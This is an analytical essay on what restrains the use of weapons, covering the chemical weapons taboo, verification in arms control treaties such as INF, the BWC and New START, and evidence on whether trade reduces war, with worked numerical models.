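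Ukraine, which has no chemical weapons, seems to fit the pattern too. In May 2024 the US State Department concluded that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, and had also used tear gas as a weapon. Russia denied it. International inspectors later found tear gas in samples from a Ukrainian trench but did not say who had used it.

Japan's different treatment of its enemies is the clearest evidence that fear of retaliation mattered. Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005) says that Emperor Hirohito approved a request to authorize gas in southern China in July 1940. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, where they might soon face Western armies, the army's chief of staff forbade them to use it. The army and the weapon were the same, so neither organizational culture nor a general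 horror of gas can explain the difference. Fear that the Americans would retaliate with gas probably explains it, though this motive is inferred from the timing.

Governments with gas do not usually use it against enemies who lack it. Armies used chemical weapons in only a small fraction of the twentieth century's wars, according to SIPRI (1997). Price mentions scores of wars in which one side had chemical weapons, the other could not reply in kind, and nobody used them. Suppose that only one side had gas in 60 wars, and that it used gas in six of them. Every victim of gas would have been unable to reply in kind, but 90 percent of the enemies without gas would have been spared.

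Deterrence cannot explain that 90 percent. Price and Tannenwald give the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Algeria, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as examples of restraint without fear of retaliation in kind. Some of these are less clear than they suggest, because SIPRI includes Spain, Korea and Algeria in its survey of actual and alleged chemical warfare, and the United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. So the examples are better evidence of a norm against lethal gas than against all chemical weapons. Some armies may also have held back because they thought they had better weapons.

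The First World War shows another limit of deterrence. Germany attacked with gas in 1915, before its enemies were ready to respond with their own. Once they were ready, the gas war continued for more than three years. Fear of retaliation may keep a government from starting a gas war, but once both sides are being gassed, each has less to lose by continuing.

The norm may have protected some people more than others. The 1899 ban applied only to wars between countries that had accepted it. Italy justified its conduct in Ethiopia by saying that Ethiopians did not deserve to be treated as a civilized nation. Price and Tannenwald think that the taboo developed partly as a rule for wars between "civilized" countries, and that this weakened it elsewhere. This explanation is hard to separate from deterrence, because the countries that Europeans called uncivilized usually had no gas. If the reports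 from Ukraine are right, they slightly support the deterrence explanation, since Ukraine is a European country that had no gas to retaliate with.

### What happened after the attacks

Governments that use chemical weapons usually deny it or make excuses. Iraq did not admit using them until the last year of its war with Iran, and then said that it supported the general ban but had a right to defend itself. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price argues that users who refuse to admit it strengthen the idea that using chemical weapons is abnormal. Denial shows that a government expects blame, but the government may also expect to avoid much of that blame by creating doubt, so denial is weak evidence that the norm will prevent the next attack.

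Threats of punishment were not always carried out either. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Bulletin (1942) printed Roosevelt's warning that the United States would retaliate in kind if Japan kept using gas against China or any other ally. The United States never retaliated with gas. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* finds that American conduct sometimes conflicted with declared policy. After the war, the people responsible for Japan's gas attacks in China escaped legal punishment.

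Britain deliberately kept quiet about enemy gas use. When reports in 1940 suggested that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, the War Office ordered that any attack should get no publicity. In 1942 the army ignored strong evidence of Japanese gas attacks in China, because retaliating might have led Japan to use gas in India. But the military chiefs still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. Legro takes this as a sign that they disliked gas warfare for reasons beyond fear of retaliation.

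This silence probably helped keep gas out of the war in Europe, but it also spared the attackers some of the blame that might have discouraged others from using gas. Price warns that violations can become routine if nobody upholds a norm, and notes that the Reagan administration largely played down Iraq's gas attacks. A government deciding how to respond may therefore have to choose between preventing escalation in the current war and discouraging attacks in later ones. Staying quiet makes most sense when an attack may have been an accident and both sides still want to avoid gas, and less sense when one side is repeatedly gassing people who cannot retaliate.

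The response to Syria in 2013 was much stronger. The United States had not taken military action over more than 100,000 casualties, but it nearly did after the sarin attack. Under threat of US military action, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans having chemical weapons as well as using them. Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack had reinforced the taboo, since most governments condemned it and both sides in Syria denied responsibility.

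He may have been right about what other governments believed, but the Syrian government used sarin again in April 2017, killing more than 80 people. President Trump ordered a missile strike on the air base involved, and a year later another chemical attack killed dozens near Damascus. By then most Western governments had long since broken with Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and Russia was protecting him at the United Nations, so further condemnation did him little harm.

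## Judging whether an arms control agreement will hold

Syria promised in 2013 to give up its chemical weapons, then used sarin again less than four years later. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of what a government will do. But a good agreement adds to a norm or a threat by setting a clear limit, providing a way to see whether anyone has exceeded it, and giving the offender something to lose. Under New START, for example, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 nuclear warheads. With only a vague norm against having too many, neither government would have known whether 1,700 was acceptable. The treaty also let inspectors check, and a side that exceeded the limit could expect the other to exceed it too.

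Some agreements forbid using a weapon in war, but many affect use indirectly, by banning possession, capping how many weapons each side may have, or keeping the technology from spreading. A government cannot use a weapon it has destroyed, and a cap may make a disarming first strike look less promising.

### Why some limits last longer than others

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They argue that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether the limit can work. A limit appeals more to states when the weapon has little military value and seems especially horrible. It works better when the line between what is allowed and what is banned is clear, few states have to agree, and each can tell whether the others are complying.

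One successful arms control agreement is the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which governments agreed to in 1995. An earlier rule on submarine attacks failed when Germany and Britain abandoned it in 1939 and 1940.

| Criterion | Blinding lasers | Submarine attacks on merchant ships |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low, because armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily | High, especially for Germany |
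| Perceived horror | High | High |
| Clarity of the line | A complete ban on one kind of weapon | Attacks allowed in some circumstances but not others |
| States needed | Many | A few naval powers |
| Ability to verify | No formal checks | Sinkings were hard to hide, but captains could lie about the circumstances |

The submarine rule did better on the last two criteria but still collapsed within months. That suggests a clear line around a weapon of little value can survive without much checking. But the ban on blinding lasers has not faced a hard test, because no army has yet had to give up one that would have won it a battle.

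Scharre and Lamberth also ask whether states can comply. To obey the rule on warning merchant ships, submarine captains had to surface, which exposed their own crews to attack, and they had no room for the people aboard the merchant ship.

The criteria do not settle why the limit on gas outlasted the limits on submarines and bombing in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth would point out that the ban on gas was complete, while the other two limits allowed some attacks. Legro argued that the limit on gas held because no powerful military service wanted to use it. Both were true, so we cannot tell from the war which mattered more.

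They also argue that whether an agreement is legally binding has almost no effect on its success, and that fear of reprisal, not international condemnation, restrains armies during war. The first point has good support, since governments have broken binding treaties and kept informal promises. The second is too strong, because many governments that had poison gas did not use it against enemies who had none.

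### What inspectors see besides weapons

Agreements to limit arms are rare even though both sides would save money by making them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. But the inspectors would also learn things that could help an attacker.

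Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Ignoring the fact that people value the future less than the present, the first state keeps the deal if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater loses once the other side discovers the cheating. G is the advantage the new weapon would bring, and k is the cost of trying.

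If λ is 20 percent, S is 30, G is 100 and k is 5, the expected gain from cheating is 15, and the deal holds only if τ is at least 37.5 percent. If the state could arm a little faster, so that λ was 25 percent, τ would have to be at least about 56 percent. States that already know how to make a weapon can arm faster, so they need closer watching.

In the first case, if satellites and spies would detect 40 percent of attempts, the two sides can agree without inspections. If they would detect only 20 percent, the state has to let inspectors in. Suppose inspections that detect more than half of all attempts would also reveal so much about the state's defenses that the other side would rather attack than keep the deal. Inspections that detect between 37.5 and 50 percent would then satisfy both sides. But if an attack became attractive once detection passed 30 percent, no level of inspection would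 work.

An arms control agreement that needs inspectors is possible only if the inspectors can check on the banned weapon without learning too much else. This is easier when the weapon is large, slow to build and kept away from other secrets. It is also easier in a country with a free press, where much of what an inspector might notice is already public.

Negotiations between the world wars fit this account well. Big warships took years to build in open shipyards, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any cheating. The great powers limited these ships in the treaties of Washington and London without inspections. They could not do the same for aircraft, because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspectors, but Britain refused, largely because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies it had.

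The two superpowers later found a way around the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Many of these missiles sat on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories, so negotiators settled on less intrusive inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

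In one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but to prove it, Saddam Hussein would have had to open his palaces and the security office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided if Saddam could have proved the programs were suspended without endangering himself. That seems too confident, because Washington wanted to remove Saddam as well as disarm him, which was why he feared the inspectors.

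A government that does not want an agreement can also use secrecy as an excuse. Soviet leaders came to think that their military's objections to inspections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be open to making a deal before anyone works out how to enforce it. The trade-off is most useful for explaining why governments that did want a deal limited ships but not planes, or missiles in silos before mobile ones.

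### Fewer agreements with inspectors

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how compliance is checked. In the strictest group, an independent body can verify what states report. In others, states report on themselves, or can only raise concerns with each other. The largest group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements, has no oversight.

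Agreements with independent verification are concentrated in the 1990s, when states made 17 of them. States made none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. The United States and Russia abandoned the INF Treaty in 2019.

These figures cover the written terms of agreements and don't measure whether governments complied. An agreement without oversight may still be easy to check, as the Washington naval treaty was. The drop after the 1990s also somewhat overstates the decline, because a lasting treaty such as the ban on chemical weapons does not need to be replaced every decade. But the loss of both treaties that let American and Russian inspectors into each other's missile bases is a real change. Wan and colleagues think such treaties require some trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable.

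### A treaty that limited defense

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the missile defenses of the United States and the Soviet Union. Strategists count such defenses as offensive when they protect cities. If either country had built a missile shield, the other would have added missiles to get through it, so they agreed to defend no more than two sites each. In 1974 they cut this to one site with at most 100 interceptors. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the treaty as an example of how one agreement can serve several aims, including disarmament, stability and gaining an advantage over the other side.

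The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was made under good conditions, because only two states had to agree, the rules applied in peacetime, and satellites could see large radars and launch sites. In 1983 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar.

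In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He did so because he wanted missile defenses against countries such as North Korea, not because of cheating. Verification can reveal violations, but it doesn't stop a state from deciding that it no longer wants an agreement.

American withdrawal made later agreements harder, though it did not make a first strike safe. When Vladimir Putin offered in 2025 to keep to New START's limits for another year, one of his conditions was that the United States not build up its missile defenses, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026).

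### Two bans, only one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in the same year as the ABM Treaty. It bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not lead either superpower to give up its biological weapons. The United States had already done so in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the program until 1992.

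Yet the Soviet Union is not known to have attacked anyone with these weapons. The convention did not stop it from building and keeping them, but something else, perhaps fear of retaliation or of an epidemic spreading back to its own population, was enough to prevent their use.

An attempt to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories without reliably catching cheats. These two objections correspond to the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so inspectors would have to see a lot to tell them apart.

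The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter. Its 193 members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while international inspectors watch. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023, completing the destruction of the roughly 72,000 tons that members had declared. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, whose owners can keep some unrelated equipment and papers out of sight.

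The Chemical Weapons Convention is much weaker against hidden stocks than declared ones. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria did not declare everything it had. Russia declared its stockpile destroyed in 2017, then poisoned a former spy in England with a nerve agent the next year.

Inspectors account for only part of the difference between the two conventions, because the weapons differ too. An army needs tons of gas, which is hard to hide, whereas a small stock of a microbe can be grown into a large one. Most armies also had less use for gas than they once did. Scharre and Lamberth cite both bans as successes despite the violations, which is reasonable if we compare them with a world where countries stockpile these weapons openly, but not if we are worried about one determined violator.

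### New START before and after it expired

New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty had been weakening for years before it expired. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023.

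New START expired on February 5, 2026. Trump had called Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's limits a good idea but never formally answered it. On February 11, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia was still observing the limits and would continue only as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

The United States has said more about its plans. A senior State Department official called Russia's lead in tactical nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover, an "intolerable disadvantage" and said the United States could deploy warheads it now keeps in reserve. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reports that within days the navy began loading more missiles onto some submarines. The air force is ready to put several warheads on each land-based missile and make all its B-52 bombers nuclear-capable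 again if the president orders it, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

Diplomacy has produced little. The United States and Russia restored a high-level link between their militaries on the day the treaty expired, and their officials met in Geneva on February 23 to discuss a wider treaty. The United States wants China included, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Putin said on October 1 that Russia was ready to return to talks, but on October 20 his deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there was no bilateral dialogue (Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026)).

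Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date and did not mention negotiations to reduce their arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries already discuss nuclear matters with Britain and France in a forum that dates from 2010. By December the United States was still not negotiating arms control with either Russia or China.

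Losing an agreement's inspections may raise the risk of nuclear use more than losing its limits. Satellite images show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that governments without this information will plan for the worst. A few hundred extra warheads would barely change the damage a nuclear war would do to either country. But a government that overestimates the other side's warheads may think its own missiles are more vulnerable than they are, and fire them early in a crisis.

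### Bans that the main users never joined

Most countries have joined the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines, and Wan and colleagues count 111 states in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia and China belong to neither treaty. Supporters of the cluster munitions treaty left a forum where any state could block agreement, set a deadline and allowed voting. This made a strong text possible, but only without the countries whose restraint would have mattered most.

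Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, but Wan and colleagues still think the convention banning them has given users a worse reputation. It may also have made mines and cluster bombs harder to buy, since fewer companies make them. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, thinks it would be hard to call a ban successful if nearly every state ratified it except those that make or use the weapon.

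Members have begun to leave the treaties banning cluster munitions and landmines. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban that December, and Finland and Poland followed in January and February 2026. About 160 states remain in the mine ban. All five countries that left border Russia, and after its invasion of Ukraine they decided that mines might help them stop an attack. Ukraine, also a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its participation in the mine ban.

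Scharre and Lamberth's criteria explain these departures well. The weapon had become more valuable to these countries, and the neighbor they feared had never joined the ban. The number of countries in a ban is therefore less useful to an analyst than whether both sides of a likely war have joined it.

### Whether agreements cause restraint

States tend to join agreements they already mean to keep. Suppose 15 of the 20 countries that could build a weapon do not want it, and only those 15 sign a ban. Every member would comply, but the ban would have changed nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) shares the strategist Colin Gray's sceptical view that hostile states will not give up the weapons they most need for their political goals. It adds that Washington often overlooks violations to preserve an agreement.

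The INF Treaty is evidence against the sceptics' view that states give up only weapons they no longer much want, because both superpowers destroyed missiles they had recently deployed at great expense. It does not refute that view, since the two governments may have wanted the missiles less by 1987. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can make agreements possible. On that view, a treaty partly results from a change in what governments want, but it can also keep limits in place after the conditions that made it possible have passed.

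A state's behavior after a limit ends is better evidence of whether the limit restrained it than its record of compliance. The American navy began adding missiles to submarines within days of New START's expiry, which suggests that the treaty had been restraining the United States. Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said Russia was keeping to the same limits without a treaty. If that is true, the limits probably suited Russia anyway, or it feared that an American buildup would outpace its own.

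The mine ban also seems to have caused some restraint. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and now has to replace them if it wants mines again. Finland and its neighbors announced that they were leaving and waited six months for the withdrawal to take effect, rather than secretly keeping or buying mines, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. For governments like these, a treaty can delay a weapon's return and give other countries warning of it.

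## Weighing what trade makes war cost

A government that attacks a trading partner usually loses the trade. The idea that this loss discourages war, often called the *commercial peace*, goes back at least to Montesquieu in 1748. Most of the evidence for it concerns war in general, not particular weapons. If trade keeps countries from using nuclear weapons or poison gas, it probably does so mainly by making wars rarer.

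Trade is *positive-sum*, meaning that both sides can gain from it. Suppose a worker in Northland can make two sacks of grain or one roll of cloth a year, and a worker in Southland can make one sack or two rolls. Each country has 100 workers. If they don't trade and each splits its workers evenly, Northland makes 100 sacks and 50 rolls a year, and Southland makes 50 sacks and 100 rolls. If Northland makes only grain, Southland makes only cloth, and they swap 100 sacks for 100 rolls, each ends up with 100 sacks and 100 rolls, which is 50 more rolls for Northland and 50 more sacks for Southland.

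Suppose Northland attacks, trade stops for two years of war, and trade then takes ten years to recover at a steady pace. Northland loses its 50 extra rolls a year during the war, or 100 in total, and about 250 more during the recovery. If it also loses the equivalent of 100 rolls in the fighting itself, it has to win something worth more than 450 rolls to come out ahead. Without trade, it would only have to win something worth more than 100.

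Northland bought 100 rolls a year, but it could have made 50 itself, so it gained only 50 from trade. Trade figures can therefore overstate what a country would lose if trade stopped. They can also understate the loss when a whole factory depends on a cheap part that nobody else makes.

Trade may also change what an attacker can win. A conqueror can seize farmland, a mine or an oil field and keep most of its value. Wealth that depends on skilled people and firms is harder to capture, because engineers can flee or work badly and foreign suppliers can stop delivering. But a brutal enough conqueror can still profit, as Germany did in the Second World War when it extracted a great deal from occupied France and Belgium, which both had modern industries. An attacker who wants a country's factories and workers has a reason not to use nuclear weapons on its cities, but that reason doesn't apply to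 an attacker who only wants to weaken a rival.

### Lost income, business lobbies and trade disputes

The simplest explanation for the commercial peace is that governments don't want to lose income. According to *Trade policy in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024), the economists Glick and Taylor found that wars between 1870 and 1997 cut trade between enemies by 85 percent while the fighting lasted. They estimated that lost trade raised the cost of the Second World War to the countries fighting it by about a third. However, a government that accepts the other costs of a world war may accept this additional cost too.

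A second explanation is that exporters, banks and their workers press the government to keep the peace. Whether this pressure works depends on who has influence, because companies that compete with imports might be glad to see trade stop. Businesses can also turn against the other country. Thoenig describes a study of Ukrainian firms after Russia's first attack in 2014. It found that trade with Russia fell most in districts with fewer ethnic Russians, as trust collapsed and nationalism grew.

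Trade may also let governments show resolve without fighting. Suppose two countries are arguing over an island, and neither knows how much the other values it. If one government imposes sanctions that cost its own economy 20, it shows that the island is probably worth at least 20 to it, since a government that valued the island at 5 would not pay that much. The other side may then compromise. Countries that barely trade have fewer ways to show resolve, and may have to send warships instead.

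If trade worked only in this last way, we might expect close trading partners to have many quarrels but few wars. But Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, found that trade reduces minor military disputes as well as deadly ones. They think countries that trade heavily signal mostly through diplomacy and politics, without even threatening force.

### How much trade reduces conflict

Oneal and Russett studied nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992, leaving out most of the two world wars because trade records were patchy. In earlier work they had estimated that a pair is 43 percent less likely to have a militarized dispute in a given year if both states depend on trade with each other.

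That figure could partly reflect peaceful countries choosing to trade. *Causes of Peace* therefore tests whether past trade helps to predict conflict even after allowing for each pair's recent disputes. The yearly chance of a dispute in which at least one soldier dies was 0.58 percent for neighbors that trade a lot, about a third lower than the 0.86 percent for neighbors that trade very little. The chance of any militarized dispute was a fifth lower. Deadly disputes also reduced trade, by about a third the following year.

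The political scientist Erik Gartzke shifted attention from trade to capital markets and development. His 2007 article "The Capitalist Peace" found that economic development, open markets and similar foreign policy interests are all associated with fewer disputes and wars. Investors can pull their money out of a country within hours of a threat, so a leader who makes one anyway shows that he is serious. Development also makes land less worth fighting over. Gartzke argued that these factors explain the peace among democracies, too. Allan Dafoe later argued that this last result came from problems in the statistical analysis, and that the link between democracy and peace was robust.

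*Make Trade not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2007) found that trade between two countries makes conflict between them less likely, while their trade with other countries makes it more likely. If Northland can buy cloth from five other countries, a war that cuts off Southland's cloth does it less harm.

They used data on conflicts from 1950 to 2000, counting shows of force as well as fighting. They then estimated how likely conflict would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. For countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart, the results were:

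| Trade with each other | Trade with the rest of the world | Yearly chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 level | 2000 level | 3.31% |
| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.63% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 1.93% |
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 2.74% |

Thirty years of globalization therefore raised the risk between close neighbors by about a fifth, from 2.74 to 3.31 percent. It barely changed the risk between distant countries. Martin and his colleagues argue that globalization still makes a world war less likely, because if every country belongs to one of two hostile blocs, none is left to replace the lost trade.

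### Why trade with others can raise the risk

Thoenig later estimated what a major war between two equally strong countries would cost each of them. If r is the percentage of a country's spending that goes on imports from its rival, and w is the percentage that goes on imports from everyone else, the loss in consumption is roughly:

Cost of war (%) = 8 + 0.46r − 0.054w

The 8 is the damage war does to the country's own productivity. Each percentage point of spending on the rival's goods adds almost half a point to the cost, because war makes those goods much harder to get. Each point of spending on other countries' goods subtracts a little, because war does not damage the factories that make them.

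In Thoenig's model, wars happen because negotiations fail. Each government knows better than its rival how much a war would hurt it, and plays this down to win concessions. If both bluff too hard, the talks collapse. When war would cost both sides more, there is more room for a deal. If C₁ and C₂ are the two costs, the chance that talks succeed is:

(C₁ + C₂)² / 16.3²

If the costs add up to 16.3 or more, talks always succeed. Suppose two similar countries each spend 2 percent on the other's goods and 20 percent on goods from elsewhere. War would cost each about 7.8 percent of its consumption, and a dispute would have a 7 percent chance of ending in war. If each shifts one percentage point of spending from its rival to other suppliers, the chance of war rises to 19 percent.

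Such a small change in trade probably doesn't matter much. Thoenig chose the 16.3 to fit the spread of his estimated costs, without data on real negotiations, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The model also includes only economic factors, so its 27 percent chance that a dispute between India and Pakistan becomes a major war ignores their nuclear weapons. It is more useful for showing that trade does little to protect these two countries, which keep clashing, from war. Each spends less than 1 percent on the other's goods, so they have almost no trade to lose.

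A Cato Institute article makes the opposite argument about global trade. It suggests that countries prefer to do business with a peaceful partner, so a country that trades widely has more to lose by attacking anyone. But outsiders mostly kept trading with the countries in the conflicts that Martin and his colleagues studied. Those countries' exports to the rest of the world did not clearly change, and their imports from it fell by only about 5 percent.

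But outsiders might react much more strongly to a nuclear attack than to a border clash. Thoenig's formula assumes that war raises the cost of trading with other countries by only 2.6 percent. If sanctions raised it by more than 8 percent, the amount by which war reduces productivity, trade with the rest of the world would make war more costly instead of less.

### Whether trade causes the peace

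Peace encourages trade, and countries with friendly governments tend to have both, so it is hard to show that trade prevents war. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using the spread of air freight. According to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, from the think tank CSIS and co-written by one of the study's authors, planes helped some pairs of countries far more than others. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is about 14,000 kilometers, while the direct flight is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so air freight changed little for them.

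Geography determined which pairs of countries gained most, so politics is unlikely to explain the extra trade. The researchers found that doubling trade between two countries cuts their chance of military conflict by roughly 30 percent. They got a similar result from the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. These results are the best answer so far to the problem of reverse causation, but they are imperfect because planes also carry tourists, students and diplomats, who might improve relations even if trade did not.

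Ahsan, Panza and Song (2022), in *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, used winds and tropical storms in a similar way, since storms disrupt shipping regardless of what governments want. They found that growing Atlantic trade between the mid-seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries cut the chance of a new conflict within Europe by about 14 percent, from 2.3 to about 2 percent. This was partly because governments feared losing the trade, and partly because trade raised wages and armies shrank. The result covers only conflict within Europe, and European powers also fought each other over colonies and sea routes elsewhere.

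Other researchers doubt the earlier statistics. A war between one country and a coalition of thirty appears in the data as thirty conflicts, although it may have had a single cause. *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* found that trade lost most of its power to predict conflict once the analysis allowed for such connections and for geography. This is a serious problem for studies that simply compare pairs of states, but it is less clear how much it affects the air freight study, which used a different method.

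### 1914 and the fear of being cut off

The First World War is the standard objection to the idea that trade promotes peace. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers, and shortly before the war the writer Norman Angell had argued that economic ties would make such a conflict cost more than it was worth. He was largely right about the cost, but it did not prevent the war.

One reply, from Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu, is that the war began among less interdependent powers in eastern Europe, not between Britain and Germany, and that alliances then drew in the others. Leaders also expected a short war, so they would have expected to lose much less trade than they did. Both points help explain why trade failed to prevent the war, but they also show how easily alliances and wishful thinking can undo its restraining effect.

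The political scientist Dale Copeland argues instead that leaders care about the trade they expect to have in the future. Suppose Northland thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Southland will soon stop selling it cloth. If Northland attacks, it gives up only a 10 percent chance of keeping trade worth 350 rolls, or 35 rolls on average. The fighting adds 100, so an attack has to win only 135 rolls' worth instead of 450. If Northland could also capture the cloth mills, fear of losing the cloth would itself be a reason to attack.

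Japan in 1941 fits Copeland's argument well. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's leaders could withdraw, run out of oil or seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, and in December they went to war. Copeland also thinks that German leaders before 1914 feared losing access to markets and raw materials, though that motive is harder to separate from their fear of Russia's growing army.

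Oneal and Russett tested Copeland's theory and found no support for it. They assumed that leaders expect recent trends to continue, in which case the theory predicts that falling trade is the most dangerous. They then compared pairs of neighbors whose trade had been steady, rising or falling for seven years. The yearly chance of a deadly dispute was 0.58 percent with steady trade, 0.61 percent with rising trade and 0.55 percent with falling trade.

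This is a weak test. The pair with falling trade began with twice as much trade as the steady pair, so it had more trade on average, which could hide the effect of fear. A seven-year trend would also miss a sudden embargo like the one in 1941. The theory is better suited to historical research, since private records can show what leaders expected.

### Russia in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 even though it had a lot of trade with Europe to lose. Europe bought most of Russia's gas exports, and the European Union got about 45 percent of its imported gas from Russia in 2021.

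Russia's trade with Ukraine itself had already shrunk. Thoenig reports that between 2012 and 2016, Russia's share of Ukrainian exports fell from 25.7 to 9.9 percent and its share of imports from 32.4 to 13.1 percent. The first attack, in 2014, had therefore weakened one reason not to attack again. This fits Martin and his colleagues' finding that countries are more likely to fight when they trade little with each other and a lot with other countries.

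Whether Russia's trade with Europe should have restrained it depends on how Putin expected Europe to respond. European countries had kept buying Russian gas after 2014, so he may have thought a boycott unlikely. Europe's dependence on Russian gas may even have made him more confident, because a boycott would also hurt Europe.

Copeland's theory explains only part of this. Russia could expect little future trade with Ukraine, which was moving closer to the European Union, so it had less to lose there. But there is little sign that Russia attacked because it feared losing its European customers. Gas prices were high, a new pipeline to Germany was finished, and the main threat to Russia's sales was the sanctions that would follow an invasion. Putin had written in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. If he valued control of Ukraine highly enough, he would have invaded even if he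 had been sure that a boycott would follow.

Both sides then used trade to pressure each other. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, and Russia cut most of its pipeline gas to Europe during 2022. Russia still kept fighting and Europe kept arming Ukraine. Russia also sold much more oil to China and India, which reduced the cost of losing its Western customers.

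### Chips and rare earths

Trade gives a government power over a partner that would suffer more if the trade stopped, as the economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945. If the seller would lose 5 from cutting off supplies and the buyer would lose 50, the seller can credibly threaten to do it and demand a lot. If both would lose 50, each may deter the other from cutting off trade, much as two nuclear states deter each other from attacking.

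The United States and China have tested each other in this way. American companies dominate the design of the most advanced chips and the software used for it, and since 2022 the US government has restricted what China can buy. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in electric motors, missiles and many other products.

In April 2025, after President Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Some foreign carmakers ran short of magnets and stopped production. In May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal. That autumn the United States extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which would have covered some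 goods made abroad. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. He and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30, and the two sides agreed to suspend both sets of autumn controls for a year.

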